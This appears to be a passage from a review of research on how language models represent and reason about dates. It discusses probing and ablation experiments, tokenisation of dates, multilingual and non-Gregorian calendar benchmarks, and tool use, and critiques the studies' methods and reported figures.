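Yes-or-no questions avoid part of this problem because the answer contains no number to raise or lower. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They used only people whose birth years the model could state correctly. With the best of ten wordings, the model answered about 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

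The researchers fitted PLS to the vectors at the last token of each name, and five directions predicted birth year with an $R^2$ above 0.8. They then moved the second person's vector along the first PLS direction, left the first person's vector unchanged, and counted how many answers changed. Edits along this direction changed more answers than edits along a random one. The PLS edits worked only in about the first half of the layers, presumably because the model has passed on the information it uses from the name by then. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

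Latitude comparisons provide a check. Llama's best accuracy on them was only 56%, and the latitude direction had less of an advantage over a random one. The edits therefore had a clearer effect on comparisons the model could do.

But El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, whichever way it changed. Suppose the question is whether Cristiano Ronaldo, born in 1985, was born before Lionel Messi, born in 1987. The correct answer is yes. If the model compares the years, changing Messi's to 1995 should not affect the answer, and changing it to 1980 should make it no. An edit that merely disrupted the model could also change the answer, and it would count as a success. Editing along a random direction is a weak control for this, since most random directions have little to do with the person. The results for Qwen are even harder to interpret, because it got at most 58% of the comparisons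 right.

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) ablated features that respond to time in Gemma 2 2B and tested the model on questions whose answers depend on the year. Answers were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer. For questions about 2020 to 2024, F1 was between 0.30 and 0.44, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 when features unrelated to time were ablated instead. Gemma evidently needs some information about time to recall such facts, though this doesn't show that it uses the directions a year probe would find.

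### Counting days in Gemma 2 2B

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, present the main evidence that the model doesn't use the date. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Their probe reads a date as a point on a circle with 365 positions, as Engels and colleagues' probe read weekdays on a circle with seven. March 15 is day 74, at an angle of 73 degrees, and June 22 is day 173, at 171 degrees. The probe's $R^2$ was at least 0.98 and reached 0.996.

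The researchers removed the probe's directions from the residual stream after layer 1, near the start of the network. If the rows of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited vector is

$$x' = x - U^{T}Ux.$$

This lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, from 39.5% to 38.9%. They then used a procedure they call distributed alignment search to train another subspace at the same layer, and removed that instead. The table shows the effect of removing four trained dimensions or four random ones in each model.

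| Model | Normal accuracy | Four random dimensions removed | Four trained dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 51.0% | 6% |

Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the model computes with the trained subspace, not with the directions the probe reads the date from.

It isn't clear how well Gemma could count days. The supplement mentions reading an integer from the first token of the answer, and Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. If accuracy depends only on that token, then when the correct answer is 99, Gemma would be marked correct as soon as it wrote the first 9. On a separate set of synthetic medical timelines, Gemma came within 20% of the correct number of days on only 10% of questions.

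### Steps of one and two months

The proposed mechanism begins with attention heads that link dates about one or two months apart. To find them, the researchers averaged Gemma's vectors for each day of the year and calculated how strongly each head would attend from every day to every other. In 24 of the 208 heads, one distance stood out strongly, and these distances clustered around 30 and 61 days. The same two distances appeared in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. There was no cluster at seven days, so the pattern doesn't come from the week.

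Removing any one head had no effect, but removing the ten strongest lowered accuracy by 17.2 points. Most of that drop came from removing two heads in layers 11 and 12. But the supplement contradicts itself about where such heads are. One passage reports none after layer 15, while another places seven of the ten strongest in layers 20 to 25.

Next, according to Fadnavis and colleagues, MLPs turn calendar positions into a duration. They measured how much of each MLP's output lay in the probe's directions and how much in the trained subspace. The first share peaked at layer 19 and the second at layer 20, which they interpret as a switch from "when" to "how long".

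This interpretation assumes that the trained subspace represents duration, which is the point in dispute. The amounts are also small, peaking at about 0.6% of the squared length at layer 20. That is 3.2 times the 0.17% that four dimensions out of 2,304 would contain for a random vector.

Some MLP features vary with the length of the month. One at layer 22 has an average activation of 0.86 for dates in 31-day months, 0.18 for dates in 30-day months and zero for dates in February. In ordinary text, though, this feature seems to respond to law enforcement terms. The researchers ablated 15 month-sensitive features one at a time and found almost no effect on the answers.

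The mechanism also leaves part of the calculation unexplained. June 22 is 99 days after March 15, with 92 days to June 15 and 7 more to June 22. Steps of 30 and 61 days add up to only 91, so later layers would have to add 1 day to correct for the month lengths and then add the remaining 7. The features that vary with month length might supply the correction, but Fadnavis and colleagues don't identify anything that adds the 7 days.

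### Why the probe's directions might not matter

Fadnavis and colleagues put much weight on the angle between the probe's directions and the trained subspace, which is about 88 degrees. Small subspaces in a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. For two random subspaces with $k$ dimensions each in a space of $d$ dimensions, the average angle is about

$$\arccos\sqrt{k/d}.$$

With four dimensions out of 2,304, this gives 87.6 degrees, and the researchers measured 87.9. They got nearly the same angle with other layers, other kinds of probe and other ways of dividing the data. The probe is therefore no closer to the trained subspace than a random choice would be.

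But their own results show that this angle is a poor guide to what the model uses. They also tried Mean-Projection, which removes directions along which the average vectors for different dates differ. These directions lie 87.3 degrees from the trained subspace, almost as far from it as the probe's directions are, yet removing four of them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points.

The difference between Mean-Projection and the probe may come from how each selects directions. The best direction for reading a date can differ from the direction along which the date changes the vector most. Suppose that one number in the vector is the date plus a lot of noise, and another is the same noise alone. A probe can recover the date exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. Removing that difference leaves the sum of the two numbers, which still contains the date.

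The probe in Gemma seems to have found a direction of this kind. Removing its directions took away about 3% of the vector's length, less than the 4% expected for a random subspace of the same size. Fadnavis and colleagues also removed the 50 sparse autoencoder features whose activations were most closely related to the date, and accuracy fell from 39.5% to 28.0%. Those features accounted for more than half of the vector's length, so some of the drop may have come from general damage to the model. Still, these results make it hard to conclude that Gemma ignores readable date information.

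On the other hand, removing four directions found by LEACE, the erasure method that Hanna and colleagues used on GPT-2, didn't lower Gemma's accuracy. This would be strong evidence that Gemma doesn't need the linearly readable date, if the removal erased the date from every position that later layers could read.

It isn't clear which positions the removal affected. One passage in the supplement describes it as acting on a single position, apparently the one just before the answer, but the printed algorithm has no such restriction. If the removal affected only that position, the tokens for March 15 and June 22 kept all their information, and attention heads in later layers could still copy it. The experiment would then be weak evidence about whether Gemma uses the dates.

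In single-digit addition, too, a probe read the answer perfectly from Gemma's activations, but removing the probe's directions didn't affect accuracy on 25 sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circular representations of numbers, which can also be read from activations, do affect addition in GPT-J. Gemma may work differently, or removing a few probe directions may often fail to show that a model uses the information.

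A high $R^2$ is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about dates. In Pythia 1.4B, the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.956 before any training and 0.998 at the end. Even random weights give different months different vectors, and a probe that identified only the month and always predicted the middle of it would have an $R^2$ of about 0.977 on the circle. The best score in Gemma, 0.996, requires some information about the day as well, but it still allows typical errors of up to about four days, so a model that relied on this reading alone would often miscount.

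### What the trained subspace might carry

The drop from 42% to 0% depends on how the researchers chose the four dimensions. The main text describes a search for the subspace whose removal minimises the model's negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. This quantity grows as the model gets worse, so minimising it would select a subspace the model can do without, and removing that subspace shouldn't ruin the answers.

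A list of symbols in the supplement gives the opposite goal, maximising the negative log-likelihood. The reported training values fit this version. They run from about −71 to −119 for Gemma 2 2B, which is impossible for a negative log-likelihood but makes sense if the researchers reversed its sign and minimised it. So the training almost certainly looked for the four dimensions whose removal would most harm the model's predictions.

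So it isn't surprising that removing them does far more damage than removing random ones. The damage also appeared on 100 questions held out of training, so the subspace isn't specific to the training examples. But a subspace can be essential to answering a question without containing the dates or the number of days. For example, Gemma's accuracy would also fall to zero if it lost the information that the next token should be a number.

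The size of the damage fits this explanation. Removing all four dimensions raised the negative log-likelihood by about 69, which divides the probability of the correct token by roughly $10^{30}$. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a negative log-likelihood of only about 12.5. If the removal had erased only the count, the model should still give some probability to the right number. In one test, none of the answers began with a readable integer.

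The sparse autoencoder features that align best with the trained subspace at layer 1 respond to forms of "to be", especially "is". They are more active in ordinary sentences containing "is" than in questions about durations. Within those questions, the subspace accounts for 11.3% of the vector's squared length at the final "is", compared with 5.0% at "January". Fadnavis and colleagues accept that these features are mainly about sentence structure. They argue that the subspace's four dimensions together still carry information about time, and that features for durations appear only near the end of the network.

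Another result supports their view. When they compared the subspace with Gemma's vectors for individual tokens, the closest matches were January, February, March and the corresponding numbers. The subspace might therefore contain both dates and sentence structure, so removing it can't show which one the answer depended on.

### Controls on other questions

The researchers asked the model 240 questions that don't involve the calendar, to check whether changing the subspace damaged its other abilities too.

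| Type of question | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without the trained subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Days between two dates | 42% | 0% |
| The sum of two numbers | 100% | 100% |
| The next number in a sequence | 100% | 100% |
| What remains after removing some items | 37.5% | 27.5% |

In a smaller test, the most likely next token stayed the same for all 40 arithmetic and trivia prompts and for 17 of 20 pieces of ordinary text, although the probabilities shifted about ten times as much as they did with random subspaces. These results rule out general damage to the model's ability to produce numbers.

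The reported controls don't rule out damage to something specific to the wording of duration questions. A useful control would keep the wording and change the subject, for instance by asking how many pages lie between page 15 and page 22, but none of them does this. When the researchers tried the subspace on duration questions with a different wording, accuracy fell by about half, from 17.5% to 8.5%, so the effect carries over to some extent.

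Removing the trained subspace also took away 19% of the vector's length, almost five times as much as removing a random one, which may account for some of the damage. It can't account for all of it, because removing the 50 date-related features took away more and did less damage. But a fairer control would use subspaces of similar size trained to disrupt some other task.

Whether there is only one such subspace is also uncertain. In Gemma, five training runs with different random starts gave similar four-dimensional subspaces. But in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, subspaces trained with 4, 8 and 12 dimensions had little in common, and the two larger ones did less damage than the smallest. If four dimensions carried the whole computation, the larger subspaces should have been able to include them, so there may be several ways to disrupt the answer.

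### Swapping dates instead of deleting them

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to swap the contents of a subspace between two questions, and predicted the new answer. Fadnavis and colleagues used the same method but deleted the subspace instead, so they could predict only that the model would fail.

Swapping activations between questions could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose we copy the contents of the trained subspace from a question about April 15 to June 22 into the question about March 15 to June 22. If the subspace carries the start date or the duration, the answer should change from 99 to 68. If it carries only the form of the question, which is the same in both, the answer should stay at 99. Fadnavis and colleagues didn't report such a swap within one model. They did try to repair Qwen by inserting date information from Gemma's subspace, but this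 recovered only 2.9% of the lost accuracy, not significantly more than with shuffled dates. They also proposed moving the vector by small amounts within the subspace to see whether the errors grew steadily, but didn't run that experiment.

The studies of birth years and day counts may not conflict, because they used different tasks and interventions. Llama has to recall Popper's birth year, and the name is a natural place to store it, whereas "March 15" is in the prompt, so later layers may be able to return to those tokens regardless of changes elsewhere. The birth-year studies also pushed vectors along directions that vary with the year, which can change an answer even if the model normally makes little use of those directions. The day-count study removed directions that were good for reading the date, which can leave the answer unchanged if the model uses the date in another form.

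Researchers could test this by swapping the methods between the two models. They could move Gemma's dates along PLS directions at the date tokens and check whether the count changes by the expected number of days. They could also delete the directions that a standard probe uses to read birth years from Llama and check whether the model can still state those years. If the first edit worked and the second had little effect, the apparent conflict would come mostly from the choice of directions and the type of edit, not from a difference between years and calendar dates.

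## Does date handling hold up on unfamiliar dates, formats and calendars?

Researchers can also test for recall without looking inside a model, by asking about dates that rarely or never appear in its training text, such as a day in 2121. If the model is less accurate on these dates than on common ones, it may be relying on recall.

Accuracy can also drop because the model misreads an odd format or doesn't know the rules of an unfamiliar calendar. In *DateLogicQA*, a set of 190 questions in seven date formats, Bhatia, Tang and colleagues distinguish errors in representing a date from errors in reasoning about a correctly represented date.

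Writing out its reasoning lets a model follow a method that its layers couldn't complete in a single prediction. Correct answers reached this way are therefore weak evidence of a general procedure inside the network.

### How tokenisers split dates

*Date Fragments* compares how different tokenisers split 10271606, which stands for October 27, 1606.

| Tokeniser | Tokens | Fragmentation ratio |
|---|---|---|
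| Ideal split | 10, 27, 1606 | 0 |
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 | 0.40 |
| Qwen and Gemma | eight single digits | 0.55 |

In the Llama 3 version, the middle token combines the last digit of the day with the first two digits of the year. The researchers measure how far each split is from the ideal one with

$$F = 0.10\,s + 0.10\,l + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta.$$

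Here $s$ is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the day, month or year, and $l$ is 1 if it loses separators such as slashes. Each is otherwise 0. $N$ is the number of tokens and $N_b$ the number in the ideal split. The last term, $\theta$, is 0 if the two splits have the same tokens and 1 if they have none in common. Llama 3 uses three tokens, the same number as the ideal split, but none of them match, so its ratio is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

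The researchers chose these weights by intuition, and the ranking is debatable. Splitting a date into single digits gets the worst score in the table, but it never mixes the day with the year, and the model can learn the digits' fixed positions. The formula also gives 0.65 for eight single digits, not the 0.55 the paper reports.

### Fragmentation and accuracy

The researchers then tested models on 6,500 questions. All the models scored at least 88% on judging whether two differently written dates were the same. They did much worse on arithmetic, such as finding the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. Llama 3.1 8B answered 34.5% of these questions correctly, GPT-4o-mini 56.7% and OLMo 2 7B 64.7%.

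Across six models and four periods, fragmentation had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy, so models tended to do worse where their tokenisers broke dates up more. Accuracy also depended on the period:

| Model | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.9% | 70.5% | 58.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 49.5% | 62.4% | 73.6% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3% | 48.8% | 50.5% | 42.8% |

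Familiarity could produce this pattern even if tokenisation had no effect, because recent dates are the most common in training text. The two explanations are hard to separate for OLMo because its fragmentation ratio also rises, from 0.07 for the years 2010 to 2025 to 0.25 for later years. Llama 3's ratio hardly changes, from 0.27 to 0.30, yet Llama 3.1 8B loses almost 8 points on future dates, so its decline probably comes mostly from something other than how the tokeniser splits them.

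The researchers also compared six date formats and found a weaker correlation of −0.42. But some models' reported accuracies on formats are identical, to two decimal places, to other models' accuracies on periods. For example, Phi's three scores on dates without separators match the smallest Qwen 2.5 model's scores on the first three periods. One of the tables probably contains a copying error, so the result for formats deserves little weight.

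Both correlations also compare models that differ in size and training. A more direct test would be to give one model the same date split in several ways.

### Rejoining the pieces

A split date does less harm if the model can put it back together. To find the layer where this happens, the researchers gave four Qwen 2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats. They trained a linear probe on each layer's vector at the last token to tell whether the two dates were the same, and recorded the first layer where the probe reached 80% accuracy.

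| Model size | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | layer 12 | never |
| 1.5 billion | layer 15 | layer 16 |
| 3 billion | layer 8 | layer 21 |
| 7 billion | layer 4 | layer 17 |

Models rejoined dates after 2025 at the same layers as dates from 1600 to 2010. The researchers conclude that larger models rejoin dates at earlier layers. The results for older and future dates support this, except for those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the results for recent dates don't.

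It is also strange that the most familiar dates take the most layers. The researchers suggest this is because the tokeniser splits the "20" in recent years unevenly, but Qwen's tokeniser splits every year into single digits. The choice of dates may explain it better. Two random dates between 1600 and 2010 nearly always differ in year, and often in century, so a probe could detect most mismatches from a digit or two. Every year between 2010 and 2025 starts with 20, so the probe needs more of the date. The early layers in the first column may therefore show where models can compare a few digits, rather than where they rejoin a whole date.

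The researchers also traced the order in which Llama 3 uses the pieces of 03122025 to judge whether it is a valid date. The order was 25, 220, 031, which follows the tokeniser's pieces rather than the year, month and day. They acknowledge they haven't evaluated this tracing method for dates.

### Dates in five languages

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this work beyond English. Their benchmark, MultiTempBench, starts from 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They translated these into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote each version in four date formats, for a total of 15,000 questions. Some dates use the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar.

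Hausa, a West African language, has much less text online than the other four languages, and tokenisers handle it poorly. Gemma 3, for example, keeps the English word "October" whole but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into three pieces. The researchers revised the fragmentation ratio so that its weights matched people's ratings of how badly tokenisers had broken up 100 dates. They also measured how well a linear probe could read dates from the models' activations, and compared both measures with accuracy.

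| Language | Correlation of fragmentation with date-arithmetic accuracy | Correlation of probe $R^2$ with overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | weak | 0.75 |
| German | weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

In the languages with the most training text, the years were usually the best predictor among the parts of the date. The researchers conclude that tokenisation limits models in Arabic and Hausa, while how well a model arranges dates internally limits it in English, German and Chinese. A regression on 285,000 individual answers showed the same split between these languages.

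This evidence is correlational. A better-trained model might have more orderly year vectors and also answer more questions correctly, without using those vectors to answer them. Probes can detect dates that a model doesn't use. The claim about languages with little training text rests on only two languages.

The strong correlation for Hausa is surprising, because models with similar fragmentation can score very differently. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 have fragmentation ratios of 0.33 and 0.32 for Gregorian dates in Hausa, but Gemma 3 4B answered 46.3% of all the Hausa questions correctly and Qwen 3 4B only 9.0%.

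Some of the overall rankings are hard to believe as measures of skill with dates. Qwen 3 14B averaged 16.8%, while the smaller Qwen 3 4B averaged 41.5%. GPT-4o scored 71.3% in Arabic but 54.3% in English, where Llama 2 7B scored slightly higher. The researchers asked for only a final answer, which may have lowered the scores of models that normally reason in writing first. If the scores partly reflect how well each model handled this instruction, the correlations do too.

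### Separating format errors from calendar errors

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) shows how much the answer format can matter. Its questions cover clock changes, time zones and week numbers. For example, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward. Every answer must follow one of five exact formats, and the researchers score format separately from correctness.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% at first because it mostly repeated the prompt instead of answering, so that score doesn't measure how well it handles calendars. When the instructions described the required forms, it scored 31.8% on questions generated from templates and 28.8% on questions with more natural wording.

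Better formatting didn't always lead to better answers. With the same instructions, Phi-4 answered 97.8% of the template questions in a valid format, up from 74.6%, but its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. Many of its errors there were evidently about time. On the natural questions its accuracy rose from 28% to 45%, so formatting problems had made its earlier score understate its ability.

The researchers also trained several small models on 60,011 template questions. The trained models answered 75% to 87% of new template questions correctly, but those with valid results on both template and natural questions scored 36 to 47 points lower on the natural ones. The natural questions don't seem to be much harder, since GPT-5-nano, without this training, scored 76.9% on template questions and 73.2% on natural ones. The trained models had probably learned rules that depended on the wording of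 the templates. They could apply these rules to new dates, so they were doing more than recalling answers, but they couldn't apply them reliably to new sentences.

### Japanese era years

Japan numbers its years from the start of each emperor's era. The Heisei era began in 1989 and ended on April 30, 2019, in Heisei 31, and Reiwa 1 began the next day. Eras have no fixed length, so a model needs the start date of each one.

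Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, tested eleven models, including five trained mainly for Japanese. The models had to convert years between the Gregorian and Japanese calendars, move dates by ten years across a change of era, and recall the birth years of Japanese people. They had to answer without written reasoning.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and the Japanese models converted years almost perfectly. They could have recalled the answers, because the four eras in the test contain only 155 numbered years. Arithmetic across a change of era was much harder. To find the date ten years after September 19, Heisei 27, a model can convert the year to 2015, add 10 to get 2025, and convert the result to Reiwa 7. Models that could do each of these steps separately often failed to combine them.

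A typical error was to give a nonexistent year like Heisei 37. The addition was correct, but the model didn't switch to the next era. Llama-3.1-8B makes similar errors when a calculation goes past December, often computing the right sum but failing to convert it to a month.

Accuracy also depended on how recent the eras were. The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b was right 99% of the time when the date moved from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% when it moved from Showa to Heisei, but it did poorly on the two earlier changes. Its training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each era's years appear in it. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.996 with the frequency of the later era's years.

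That correlation comes from only four changes of era, but it is what we'd expect if the model relied on familiar era years. A model that knew the starting dates and used a general procedure should handle all four changes equally well. The sample question and answer printed in the paper are wrong, because they add about three years instead of ten. If the researchers used this example in their prompts, it may have misled the models.

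All the models recalled birth years better in the Gregorian calendar than in the Japanese one. Some answered with a Gregorian year even after three examples in the Japanese format. The models seem to store most birth years in Gregorian form and convert them unreliably.

### The weekday of a given date

*Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026) compares asking for a date's weekday with asking for its day pillar, which is the day's name in a traditional Chinese cycle of 60 days. A model could answer both questions with the same procedure, by counting the days from a date it knows to the target date and taking the remainder after division by 7 for the weekday or 60 for the pillar. If the target is 100 days later, the weekday moves forward by 2 and the pillar by 40.

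When models had to answer without written reasoning, those with at least 4 billion parameters gave the right weekday for 34% to 84% of 100 dates. Always giving the most common weekday would have scored 21%. No model got more than 4% of the day pillars right for the same dates.

The researchers think the models recall weekdays from text, where a weekday often appears next to its date. The answers were 7 to 12 tokens long, too short to count out the days in writing. Between 62% and 96% of the errors were off by one day, compared with the 33% expected if the wrong weekdays were picked at random.

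A faulty calculation could also produce these near misses. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date falls one weekday later each year, or two if February 29 comes in between. A model that missed one leap day would therefore be off by one weekday. The day-pillar results don't show which explanation is right, because even a model that could count perfectly would fail if it didn't know the pillar of any date to start from.

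The models' written reasoning shows that this starting point was a large part of the difficulty. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters stated a correct pair of date and pillar in at most 1% of their attempts. The later Qwen3.6 usually stated a wrong pair. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, 39% of its wrong answers matched the result of counting correctly from one of those wrong pairs, compared with 6% expected by chance.

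The two Qwen3.8 models stated a correct pair at least 99% of the time and a correct count at least 94%. With the same token limit, they answered 92% and 87% of the day-pillar questions correctly. So current models can do long calendar calculations in writing, even for a cycle whose answers they can't give immediately.

A model that reasons in writing can still apply a faulty rule. *S³* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, includes a transcript of almost 27,000 tokens from a version of Qwen3 4B. The model starts correctly with Sunday, April 1, 2012, and then moves forward one weekday for each year. It puts April 1, 2016 on a Thursday instead of a Friday because it misses that year's leap day, and it also misses those in 2020 and 2024.

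### Converting between calendars

Miao, Fu and Wei (2025), in *SPAN*, tested language models on date conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka, an Indian calendar. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date five days later in another. The researchers set "today" to July 1 of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060 and generated 37,380 questions.

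Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged only 34.5%, although they usually wrote 150 to 300 tokens of reasoning. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so this score doesn't describe current systems. It may also overstate the older models' ability, because the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was "yes", so a model that tended to agree would score well without converting anything. The models did score 19 points higher on these questions than on those that asked for a date.

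Accuracy fell sharply for future dates. The rules of the Hebrew calendar are the same in 2050 as in 1990, so a model that applied them should do equally well in both years. The decline suggests that the models relied on pairs of dates they had seen together. Accuracy tended to be better for past dates, whereas we would expect it to fall for distant past dates too if the models had counted from a known date near the present.

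The models were also 4 to 17 points better at converting from the Gregorian calendar than to it. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because training text more often starts with the Gregorian date. If so, the models learned some of these conversions in only one direction, which is another sign that they were recalling them.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that writes long chains of reasoning, scored 59.3%. The best method, which had GPT-4o write a short program that called a calendar-conversion function, scored 95.3%. The researchers used the same function to produce the correct answers, so the test couldn't detect errors in the function. GPT-4o could usually turn the question into the right code, which avoided most of the errors it made without the function.

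### Facts, code and tools

Code can make up for a missing procedure, but not for a fact the model doesn't know. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) separates these two problems. Each of its 600 puzzles gives several clues, such as a historical event, a president's term or a weekday, and asks for every date that fits them all. A second version of the puzzles replaces clues that require outside knowledge with the dates they refer to.

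| Model | Original puzzles | Puzzles with dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |

All three models, which OpenAI released in 2025, could write out their reasoning. Much of their difficulty evidently came from recalling history or combining it with the other clues. Web search helped with the original puzzles, but the models nearly always did better when the dates were spelled out. Letting GPT-5 run code made it less accurate on the original puzzles.

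A model with access to tools also has to decide when to use them. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* rates finding the weekday of an arbitrary date as hard, meaning that most models can't do it reliably without a tool. Across dates and 14 other kinds of task, a linear probe on a model's activations could predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

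The models didn't use this information well. They often called tools for easy questions, and when the researchers discouraged this, the models also made fewer calls on hard ones. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to first consider whether it needed a tool lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described the call but never made a valid one.

Date software can be wrong too, especially for unusual dates. *DateSAT* cites a bug found in 2026 in the date library used by the programming language PHP. Two conversions that should have given the same result differed by a day for dates in February of the year 0.
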